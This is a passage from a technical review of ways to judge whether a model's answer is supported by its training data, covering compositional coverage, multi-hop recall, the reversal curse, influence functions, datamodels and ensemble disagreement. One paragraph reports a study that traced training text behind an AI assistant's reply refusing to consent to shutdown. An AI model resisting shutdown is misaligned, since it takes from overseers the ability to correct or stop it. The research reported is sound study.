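Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give a stricter test that uses only inputs and outputs. Consider a two-step lookup. One table turns a fragment of the input into a hidden value, and another combines that value with the rest of the input, the context, to give the output. The learner never sees the hidden value. Suppose the training data are as follows, with a dash for combinations that do not occur:

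| Fragment | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | red | blue | – | – |
| Q | red | blue | green | – |
| R | – | – | – | yellow |

1. Compare fragments in the contexts they share. P and Q give the same output in contexts 1 and 2 and never disagree, so they count as functionally equivalent.
2. Swap them. Replacing P with Q turns the new input "P in context 3" into a training example. The new input is therefore covered, and the predicted output is green.
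3. Try the same for "P in context 4". Only R occurs there, and R shares no context with P or Q, so no swap leads to a training example and the input is not covered.

A chain of swaps can also cover an input. If further data showed Q and R agreeing in two other contexts, P could be swapped for Q and Q for R, which would cover "P in context 4" even though P and R never share a context.

Two fragments are k-equivalent if they agree in at least k shared contexts and disagree in none. Chang and colleagues treat every possible input as a point in a graph and join two points if they differ only by a swap of k-equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs connected to at least one training example. It depends only on the data, so one can compute it before training a model.

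A swap can still mislead, because P and Q might have different hidden values and agree by chance. If outputs are assigned at random from 50 options, P and Q will agree by chance about once in 50 in one given context, and about once in 2,500 in two. Agreement in more shared contexts is therefore stronger evidence that their hidden values match.

### How much evidence a model needs

To test the account, Chang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style Transformers from scratch on random lookup tables with 50 tokens. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing, however long the models trained. They could not have done better, because these inputs needed a table entry that never occurred in training, and a random entry can't be inferred.

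Among covered inputs, models trained on 10,000 examples were more accurate the larger the k at which an input was still covered. They learned inputs with many supporting contexts early, but after 50,000 passes through the data they were still slow to improve on inputs with few. At k = 1, 5,000 examples covered every test input built from familiar table entries, but the models needed about 20,000 examples, out of roughly 61,000 possible combinations, to get them all right. So k works better as a graded reliability score than as a yes-or-no test of coverage.

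Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs for a two-step lookup. With n tokens, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training examples must grow as

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent c is 2 if one shared context is enough evidence and 2.25 if two are needed, and it approaches 2.5 as the number needed, k, grows. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as much data. For three steps, the exponent was 2.58, or about six times as much data. The exponents were the same for models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, so the data requirement grew just as fast for larger models.

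Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before its answer, slowed the growth in required training data. Training models to output the hidden values as well lowered the exponent for three steps from 2.58 to 1.76, and the required data grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. Each written step turns part of a long lookup into a short one. When one token affects the output both directly and through the hidden value, two fragments with the same hidden value are interchangeable only if they also share that token. On this task, models trained for the usual time fell short of full accuracy even with nearly every combination in the training data. Writing out the steps reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

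### Combining facts from memory

Factual questions can have the same two-step structure. "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" requires finding the friend and then the friend's birthday. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Some of these people also appeared in training texts that combined two facts, and the rest appeared only in texts that gave single facts. With the best of nine training mixes, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about the first group and 1% about the second. It still got 82% of single facts right for the second group. No mix raised the second group's two-step accuracy above 2%.

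The role a fact plays in training also seems to matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* that a model could use a fact as the second step of a new question if the fact had already served as a second step in training. If the fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, even though it could recall the fact. Their analysis suggests that the model's lower layers found the intermediate entity, but its upper layers had learned only to output stored answers, not to look up anything further. A looped model, which passes its activations through the same layers twice, did much better. But on the synthetic corpus in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), an existing looped model answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate entity had appeared in no two-step example. Two variants of a new looped design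 answered nearly all of them when trained to predict only the answer. With training on every token, as in ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

Large deployed models do better than these experiments might suggest. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. Gemini's training corpus is not public, so some of those facts may have appeared together in it. Models may also handle facts learned from ordinary text differently from invented ones. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two facts taught by fine-tuning (further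 training on a small dataset), but could combine one such fact with a natural one. A flag based on the toy results would probably reject many questions that current models answer correctly, especially when the models can write down the intermediate step.

### New sequences that compute old functions

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a combination of program operations is truly unseen only if the function it computes from start to finish is new. They call two sequences of operations composition equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. For example, "sort" puts the letters of a string in order and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. Sorting before or after taking the mode gives the same result, so a model that has learned one order already has the answers for the other. Order does matter for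 "filter", which keeps only vowels, and "shift", which moves each letter one place forward in the alphabet. Filtering and then shifting turns "ade" into "bf", but shifting and then filtering gives "e".

They trained some models on final outputs only ("direct" models) and others on the intermediate results as well ("step-by-step" models). With six random substitution tables, chosen so that no two sequences were equivalent, direct models got 0% of unseen sequences right at every length from two to six. Step-by-step models of the same size were nearly perfect. With string operations like those above, direct models' accuracy was 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all of them did.

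The 4% figure depends on a very broad definition of equivalence, which links two sequences if their outputs match on just 1% of inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues required a match on 95% of inputs, the model scored 84% on the supposedly unrelated test sequences, because many still partly overlapped with training sequences. A useful reliability score would therefore have to measure partial overlap, since a check for near-identical functions would wrongly flag many sequences that the model can handle.

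Step-by-step models have a different weakness, which Pruthi and colleagues measure as a shift in module coverage, where a module is a single operation. For sequences of length L, the shift in positions is

D = (1/L) Σᵢ Σₜ P_test(Tᵢ = t) · log [P_test(Tᵢ = t) / P_train(Tᵢ = t)],

where P(Tᵢ = t) is the share of sequences with operation t in position i. D is zero if every operation is as common in each position as it was in training, and infinite if a test sequence has an operation where no training sequence had it. A similar measure compares pairs of neighbouring operations. As D rose, accuracy fell for both kinds of model. D describes a whole test set, but its ingredients also apply to one input, since one can look up how often each operation appeared in its position.

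To test whether equivalence also matters in real code, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the outputs of programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the tested functions, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing function names with random strings did not remove the effect. The programs also differed in length and the libraries they used, so equivalence may not explain the whole gain.

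*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) examined whether training coverage was related to success on individual tasks. Models had to write a program that transforms grids of numbers, given three examples of inputs and outputs. Training used 450 programs with a single operation (depth 1) and 100 that nested operations two deep (depth 2). On 500 new depth-2 tasks, Qwen3-8B found a correct program within 64 attempts for 25.1% of tasks whose outer operation had appeared in depth-1 training and 13.2% of the others.

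The model succeeds nearly twice as often on tasks with this feature, but the feature alone is a weak predictor of success. Its AUROC is about 0.59, since 57% of the tasks the model failed also had a familiar outer operation. Tasks with and without a familiar outer operation also differ in other ways, because operations that need several computed arguments cannot be the outer operation at depth 1. In a run with 250 depth-2 examples, the model solved none of the 33 tasks whose outer operation was "subgrid", although 18 training programs had that outer operation. It solved 69% of the tasks whose outer operation was "canvas", which was the outer operation in only 13 training programs.

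Training on nominal combinations again helped little. Success on depth-2 tasks was at most about 1% when simpler programs could do the same thing as the depth-2 training programs. It was 18.3% when they could not and the examples in the prompt also ruled out simpler solutions. Adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the 100 depth-2 and 450 depth-1 training examples lowered success from 20.4% to about 12.5%, perhaps because there were too few examples to teach both the reasoning and the programs.

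### The reversal curse

In a well-known early example of missing coverage, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then could not say who composed Abyssal Melodies, although they could work it out when the statement was in the prompt. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Chang and colleagues' account predicts this, because seeing a fact in one order gives no evidence about which fragments are interchangeable in the other order.

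Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that standard training to predict the next token still left reversal accuracy near 0%, including in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In one of their datasets, a model trained from scratch on 19,800 facts in both directions still failed to reverse another 200 that appeared in only one direction. Hiding parts of the text and training models to fill them in raised accuracy to between 17% and 100%, depending on the dataset and method. Accuracy fell back to zero if the model never had to predict, during training, the name that the reversed question asks for. Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

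*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that showing facts in both orders largely removes the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a different data recipe to raise a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50%. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, overcame the curse with a new model design and without specially augmented data. These tests do not show how often the largest current models fail in this way. The corpus probably contains both orders of a well-known fact, so the risk is greatest for obscure facts that appear only once or twice.

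### Tasks whose parts nobody can list

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic tasks, in which researchers chose both the components and the rule for combining them. Chang and colleagues' algorithm for computing coverage requires fixed-length inputs, each with one correct output. Their random tables also removed regularities that real tasks have. For example, the order of the numbers doesn't matter when adding, and a model that has learned this can be right about 7 + 5 after seeing only 5 + 7. A model may therefore still solve an input outside coverage, even though swapping fragments cannot solve it.

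Coverage is practical to compute when designers have already listed the parts a system combines, such as a robot's fixed set of actions and objects. Nobody can make such a list for open-ended language. Wiedemer and colleagues note that even the rule by which language combines its parts is unknown in advance and would have to be learned. A question about a friend's birthday splits into two facts, but a request for advice on a difficult letter has no such clear division, so two analysts could divide it differently and disagree about whether the training data cover it.

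## Influence functions and datamodels

Counts and coverage tests work only if someone can name the facts or parts that an input requires. Attribution methods instead trace the model's output on an input back to individual training examples. An example's influence is the estimated change in that output, or in the loss, if the example had slightly more or less weight in training. An answer that depends on only a few unusual examples, or on none that are relevant to the question, might be worth flagging as a possible error.

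### Deriving the influence of one example

Deleting a training example and retraining the model measures that example's effect directly, but this is too slow to repeat for every example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a method from robust statistics that estimates this effect without retraining. To derive the estimate, let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, θ the model's parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

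1. Add a small weight ε to one example z. The best parameters now depend on ε, because θ(ε) minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).
2. At a minimum, the gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to each parameter, written ∇) is zero, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. This gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ̂, which describes how the average loss curves.
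4. Solve for the change in the parameters: dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Choose a quantity of interest f, such as the loss on a test input or the model's score for an answer, and apply the chain rule:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The right-hand factor is the direction in which example z pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian makes this push larger in directions where moving the parameters raises the loss on the other examples only slightly. The left-hand factor converts this movement into a change in f. Deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted effect is −1/n times the influence.

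For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the same number θ for every input, the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss is ½(y − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 3, and H is 1. The gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on θ is +3, and deleting it should change θ by −3/4, or −0.75. The true change is −1, because the mean of the other three values is 2. The discrepancy comes from treating a deletion as a tiny change, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.

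A training example's influence on a prediction depends on more than its similarity to the test input. Koh and Liang derived the influence formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and found that training examples with a high loss have more influence, so outliers can have a large effect. They also found training images that harmed the model's prediction on a test image with the same label. For example, one picture of a 7 lowered the model's confidence that another picture showed a 7, because the two were very different as inputs to the model.

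### Approximations for large models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Logistic regression meets these conditions. When Koh and Liang deleted training images of handwritten digits one at a time and retrained such a model, the changes in loss for the 500 most influential images closely matched the predictions. Neural networks generally break both assumptions. Their Hessians are also too large to store, since the Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

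Koh and Liang avoid the size problem by never writing out the matrix H. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, and repeated multiplications converge on H⁻¹∇f. Once that vector is known for a test input, computing each training example's influence requires only that example's gradient and a dot product. But finding the vector can take thousands of multiplications per test input.

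Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached models of 52 billion parameters, when the largest earlier application had 300 million. They used two substitutions:

- In place of H, they used G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never curves downwards, and the damping term λI adds a little upward curvature in every direction, so that an inverse always exists.
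- To invert this matrix, they used a method called EK-FAC. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of G from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full part has 10¹² entries and each small matrix has about a million.

EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and much faster. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that running more iterations reduces the iterative method's error, while EK-FAC's error doesn't change after fitting. They conclude that EK-FAC is more accurate for large models, but their formula for its error assumes that EK-FAC finds the true directions of curvature exactly. Grosse and colleagues left out the attention layers and searched only a fraction of the training corpus, so they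 probably missed some of the most influential text.

Both sets of researchers cite evidence that influence functions are unreliable in deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were a poor match for what happens when one deletes an example and retrains. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to the two broken assumptions and identified what the damped formula does estimate. It is the response of a different minimisation problem, which starts from the trained parameters θˢ:

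(1/n) Σ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here h(θ, xᵢ) is the model's output on training input xᵢ, and D measures how far that output has moved from its current value. The formula therefore describes a small adjustment that fits z slightly better while barely changing the model's other outputs or its parameters. It does not describe what the model would have learned without z. Grosse and colleagues accept this and expect their scores to miss large reorganisations during training. This seriously limits the scores' use for predicting success on unfamiliar inputs, because a model may acquire a general rule through such a reorganisation.

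### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) estimates the influence of training examples by training many models on different subsets of the data, instead of approximating it with calculus. A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts a trained model's output on one target input from a list of which training examples were included. Building one takes four steps.

1. Draw a random subset of the training data, for example half of it.
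2. Train a model on the subset and record its output on the target. Ilyas and colleagues recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer.
3. Repeat with many more subsets.
4. Fit a linear formula, margin ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢ, where the sum runs over the examples included in the subset. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to zero.

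The same trained models can be used for every target, since each can classify all the test images. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds to train on one A100 graphics processor, for a total of about 1,400 hours. On new subsets, the formulas' predicted margins had a correlation of over 0.99 with the true margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per subset. When the researchers removed chosen groups of images instead of random ones, the correlation between predicted and true effects was still 0.96.

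Datamodels can estimate how much training data a correct prediction depends on. The data support of an input is the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes newly trained models misclassify it on average. Among 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, about half had an estimated data support of 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images, and a fifth had one of under 40. Mislabelling training images changed predictions with fewer images than removing them did, and for half of the test set, 35 well-chosen images per test image were enough.

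### How accurately attribution predicts retraining

Researchers use the linear datamodeling score to compare attribution methods. To compute it for one test input, they make many copies of the training set, each missing a random subset of the examples (1%, for instance). They retrain the model on each copy and record its output on the test input. They also predict each output by adding up the estimated effects of the missing examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test inputs, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It measures how well a method ranks training sets for a fixed input, whereas AUROC measures how well a reliability score ranks inputs for a fixed model.

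Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, achieved a nearly perfect score. Earlier methods had struggled partly because the random seed affects a model in ways that no attribution method can predict from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the random choices and predicted how one specific model would have turned out with different training data, which suits a flag for a deployed model. They then computed the influence exactly, using an algorithm called REPLAY. It works through the training updates from last to first, adding up how the weight of each training example affected the final output at every step.

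With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than chance. Scores dropped as more data was removed, because a linear approximation holds only near the original training set. The language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, so they traced outputs to the fine-tuning examples and not to the far larger pretraining corpus. MAGIC also works only if the training outcome changes smoothly with small changes in the examples' weights, which is not the case for many standard training recipes. The simplest fix is to start the analysis from the model after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the influence of all the data used before that point.

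The main obstacle is compute, because each test input needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced this by measuring combinations of test inputs. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one pass can compute the influences on any weighted sum of the test losses. They made a limited number of these measurements, then estimated each input's influences as the best approximation they could form from them. The table shows the linear datamodeling scores for 500 test inputs of SPELL, the better of their methods on this measure. TinyStories is a collection of short children's stories, on which they fine-tuned a small language model.

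| Replays for 500 inputs | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact, MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

A fifth of the computation gave about half of the accuracy. A better choice of combinations would not help much: even when Chen and colleagues chose the approximation with full knowledge of the exact influences, the CIFAR-10 scores with 1% of the training data removed were only 0.39 for 50 measurements and 0.52 for 100. Test inputs evidently depend on the training data in too many different ways for a few shared patterns to capture. Their other method, MAGE, reproduced the table of all influences with a relative error of only 0.16 at 100 replays, but its linear datamodeling score was 0.34. Relative error gives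 most weight to inputs with large influences, whereas a flag has to work on every input.

Running 100 replays for 500 inputs still takes as much compute as roughly 0.6 to 1 full training runs per input, and Chen and colleagues' method adds a further pass for each replay. No operator could do this for every question put to a large model. Exact influence is more useful as a research standard for checking, on a small sample, scores that take less compute.

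### From an effect on the output to correctness

Even a perfect linear datamodeling score would not show whether a model's answer is right. In the example with four numbers, giving the value 6 more weight raises the prediction above 3. If the true value for a test input is 5, this lowers the loss, and the influence on the loss is −6. If the true value is 2, the loss rises, and the influence is +3. The prediction changes by the same amount in both cases, so whether the training example helps or harms depends on the label. Datamodels have the same limitation, because computing the margin between the correct class and the others requires knowing the correct class.

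For a new input, one can use the model's own answer in place of the missing label. The influences then show which training examples support that answer, and they do so equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

An appendix to the datamodels paper tests how well influence predicts correctness, but its setup differs from what flagging likely errors would require. It uses empirical influence, a simpler estimate from Feldman and Zhang (2020). The influence of a training example on an image is the share of models that classify the image correctly when their training subset includes the example, minus the share that do so when it doesn't. Ilyas and colleagues added up these influences to predict whether a network trained on a new subset would classify the image correctly. The AUROC was 0.529 with estimates from 25,000 networks and 0.555 with 100,000, little better than guessing. Using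 margins instead of right-or-wrong results raised it to 0.653, and fitting a datamodel raised it to 0.724.

These figures compare networks trained on different subsets and tested on the same image, so they do not measure how well influence would rank different images for one network. The fits also used true labels. Datamodels predicted the margin averaged over 100 networks almost perfectly, but for individual networks, taken one image at a time, the rank correlation was 0.32. Whether a particular network gets an image right depends in large part on training noise, which cannot be predicted from the list of examples it was trained on.

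### Scores that need no label

A reliability score based on influence has to use some property of the influences other than their effect on the true loss. One candidate is support, the number of training examples one would have to remove to change the model's answer. In a linear datamodel fitted to that answer, removing an example lowers the margin by that example's weight. If the margin is 3 and the largest weights are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.6, removing those three examples changes the answer, but if every weight is 0.01, it takes 300 removals.

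It seems reasonable to trust an answer less if removing three training examples would change it. But data support depends partly on the margin, which a classifier provides without extra computation, so it is useful for predicting errors only if it adds information beyond ordinary confidence. Ilyas and colleagues used data support to study brittleness and did not test whether it predicts errors. High data support also does not guarantee correctness. The skin-lesion network that relied on surgical ink had many training examples supporting its rule, so removing a few would not have changed its answers.

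Another candidate is how concentrated a prediction's support is among the training examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang looked for test images that depend on a single training image. They measured memorisation of a training example as how much more likely a model is to get it right when it is included in training than when it is left out. Some memorised examples also markedly changed the model's chance of being right about one test image, usually a close look-alike. Memorising the example helps in such cases because it is the only one of its kind in the training data.

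Later work on datamodels found that empirical influence was a very noisy estimate overall when there were fewer networks than training images, though it may still pick out the few strongest pairs, which were what Feldman and Zhang needed. The data-support results show that dependence on small groups of images is also common. Influence can be concentrated whether the model is right or wrong. If the training set contains a near-duplicate of the test image, that image's influence will dominate and the model will probably be right, but if the one similar training image has the wrong label, the influence will be just as concentrated and the model will probably be wrong.

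Conflict among the supporting examples is a third possibility. The total influence in favour of an answer minus the total against it is about zero for every input, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero, so their influences on any quantity do too. In the four-number example, the influences on θ are −2, −1, 0 and +3. Chen and colleagues observed nearly the same in real networks, where the influences on each test input averaged close to zero. Squaring the influences before adding them avoids the cancellation and estimates the variance of the prediction, which is a form of disagreement among models.

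One could instead check whether only the most influential training examples agree in their labels. In Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels, the largest positive weights usually belonged to similar images of the same class and the largest negative weights to similar images of other classes. Some conflict is therefore normal, and a threshold would have to separate ordinary from unusual conflict.

In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, every influence on the test loss is multiplied by one minus the probability that the model gives to the test input's label. If the model's own answer is used as the label, all the influences shrink as its confidence grows. A score based on their total size would therefore partly repeat the model's confidence. To show that any of these measures is worth computing, researchers would need to compare its AUROC with that of the model's confidence on the same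 inputs, including some out of distribution.

### Supporting text and similar text

In language models, a flag based on support also depends on finding the right training text. Grosse and colleagues showed in 2023 that the most influential text changes with model size. One test input was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short word sequences with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared few words with the reply but were related in theme. One came from a novel in which a ship's computer talks with its crew before a dangerous manoeuvre, and another described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

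If this pattern is general, counting matching phrases will miss much of what large models draw on, and influence functions could find it. Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few. A passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt, a limitation that resembles the reversal curse.

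Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against Bae and colleagues' adjusted objective, not against retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom later found that EK-FAC predicted the effect of removing data from Gemma-2B's fine-tuning set no better than chance, which makes it harder to treat the top-ranked passages as causes. This does not refute the 2023 findings, because removing a random 1% of the examples usually leaves the few most influential ones in place. A list of top passages can be informative even if the sum of thousands of weak influences is mostly noise.

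Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on practical tasks in *DATE-LM*. They argue that earlier tests of tracing facts to their sources were too easy, because the supporting text shared words with the question and its answer, so a keyword search could find it. They trained models on altered facts, for example with Google in place of Microsoft, so that matching words would no longer identify the source. On Llama-3.2-1B, keyword search then ranked 24% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 49% for EK-FAC and 58% for a plain comparison of gradients without a Hessian.

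Jiao and colleagues' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat simple retrieval. Comparing the model's representations of the texts, without estimating influence, reached 55% on the same model, more than EK-FAC, and tied with the best gradient method on Llama-3.1-8B, at 63%. The attribution scores did carry causal information, since removing the examples they ranked highest and retraining changed the models' factual answers the most.

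A second task, finding a few dozen unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, shows how easy it is to mistake resemblance for support with these methods. In a harder version, Jiao and colleagues included safe refusals of harmful requests among the harmless examples. These refusals resemble unsafe examples in topic and style but teach the opposite behaviour. On Llama-3.2-1B, EK-FAC's average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.33, while that of WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). A measure of conflict would face the same difficulty, because it has to distinguish examples that favour an answer from similar ones that oppose it.

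In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) designed a test around this distinction for retrieval methods, not influence functions. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects and trained nine language models on them. For each article, they made look-alikes that kept the topic, the names and much of the wording but removed or altered the facts needed to answer questions about the article. Given a model's response, a method had to rank the article that supported it, or a faithful paraphrase of that article, among its top ten.

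The best of eleven standard retrieval methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, found the source for 37.3% of responses on average. A ranker trained to reject the look-alikes reached 52.2%. The two success rates were 55.7% and 77.2% on plainly worded questions, but only 12.0% and 17.7% on indirectly worded ones. The ranker learned from responses with known sources, which developers lack for ordinary training data, and searched only a small, fully known collection. It still missed the source in nearly half of the cases, so a failed search for supporting text is weak evidence that an answer has no support in the training data.

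## Disagreement among models that fit the same training data

One can test whether the training data determine the answer to a new input by comparing several models that fit the data about equally well. If the models disagree, at least one is wrong, and it may be the deployed model. Agreement among the models can therefore serve as a reliability score, which can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

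### Leverage in linear regression

The simplest case is fitting a straight line. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each training output is a point on the true line plus random noise with variance σ². Repeating the experiment with fresh noise would give a slightly different line each time. The variance of the fitted value at a new input x is

σ² · [1/5 + (x − 3)²/10],

where 3 is the mean of the training inputs and 10 is the sum of their squared distances from it. The factor in brackets is the leverage of x. It is 0.2 at x = 3, 0.6 at x = 5 and 5.1 at x = 10. The 1/5 comes from uncertainty about the height of the line. The other term comes from uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x is from the middle of the data.

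Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it can't show whether a straight line is the wrong model. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best line is then about 6x − 7, which predicts 53 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Predictions from refitted lines would have a standard deviation of only 0.23 there, so they would agree closely but all be wrong by about 47. Even at x = 3, in the middle of the data, they would all be wrong by about 2.

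For any group of models, the average squared error on an input equals the squared error of their mean prediction plus the variance of their predictions. Disagreement measures only the variance, which at x = 10 is about 0.05, while the squared error of the mean prediction is about 2,209.

### Ensembles trained from different seeds

Neural networks have no such simple formula, but one can train several and compare their predictions. The members of a seed ensemble have the same architecture and training data and differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The reliability score is high when their predictions for an input are close. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, this method does not explicitly compare the input with the training inputs. The ensemble detects an unfamiliar input only if its members'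 predictions for it differ, which one has to check by experiment.

Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the two features are equal in every training example. The data then determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not the difference θ₁ − θ₂, and gradient training leaves the difference at its random starting value. Models trained from different starting values all agree on the input (2, 2). On (3, 1) the prediction is 2(θ₁ + θ₂) + (θ₁ − θ₂), so they disagree by an amount that depends on how widely the starting values vary.

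*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that ensemble disagreement measures the training procedure rather than the model's epistemic uncertainty. If training does not fully determine the predictor, disagreement reflects noise from random initialization. If it does, disagreement falls to zero even where real uncertainty remains. Dependence on initialization is the smaller problem for flagging inputs the model may get wrong, because doubling the spread of starting values in the example doubles every disagreement and leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Zero disagreement everywhere is more serious because the inputs can no longer be ranked.

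Large disagreements about individuals can lie behind nearly identical average scores. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several models 100 times on simulated risk data. With 500 training cases, logistic regression averaged 73.4% accuracy and a network with two hidden layers 73.0%. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the central 95% of the predicted risks spanned the following widths:

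| What changed between trainings | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of 500 cases | 26 points | 49 points |
| New sample of 5,000 cases | 8 points | 15 points |
| Same 500 cases, new seed | 0 points | 14 points |

Miller and Blume describe the effect of changing the random seed as comparable to that of resampling the data. With 500 cases, however, the seed's effect was little more than a quarter as large, so an ensemble of models differing only in seed would have shown only part of the uncertainty due to the small sample.

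They also measured how often two retrained models make different decisions about the same person. If 90 of 100 models recommend treatment, this flip rate is 18%. On records from GUSTO-I, a trial in heart-attack patients, the networks' predicted risks of death varied most for high-risk patients. The treatment threshold was only about 7%, so much of this variation changed no decision. The flip rate is therefore more relevant than the spread in predicted risk for an operator who acts on a threshold.

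### Imitating retraining with gradients

Training 100 networks is practical only when they are small. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, start from one trained model and imitate the rest. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation, has four steps:

1. Draw n examples at random from the n training examples, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
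2. Use the influence formula to estimate how the parameters would shift if the model were trained on this sample.
3. Record the shifted model's prediction on the new input.
4. Repeat many times and take the standard deviation of the predictions.

For a large training set, the square of this score is approximately

Σ rᵢ² · [∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ)]²,

where f is the model's prediction, H is the Hessian of the training loss and rᵢ is the model's error on training example i. The squared bracket measures how similar the new input is to that example, in terms of the model's gradients. The score is therefore high if the training data constrain the prediction weakly, or if the model makes large errors on similar training examples.

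Taking training errors into account improves on leverage. In the example with y = x², the line misses the training points by up to 2, and the formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.1 at x = 10, up from 0.23 with noise alone. This is still far below the actual error of 47.

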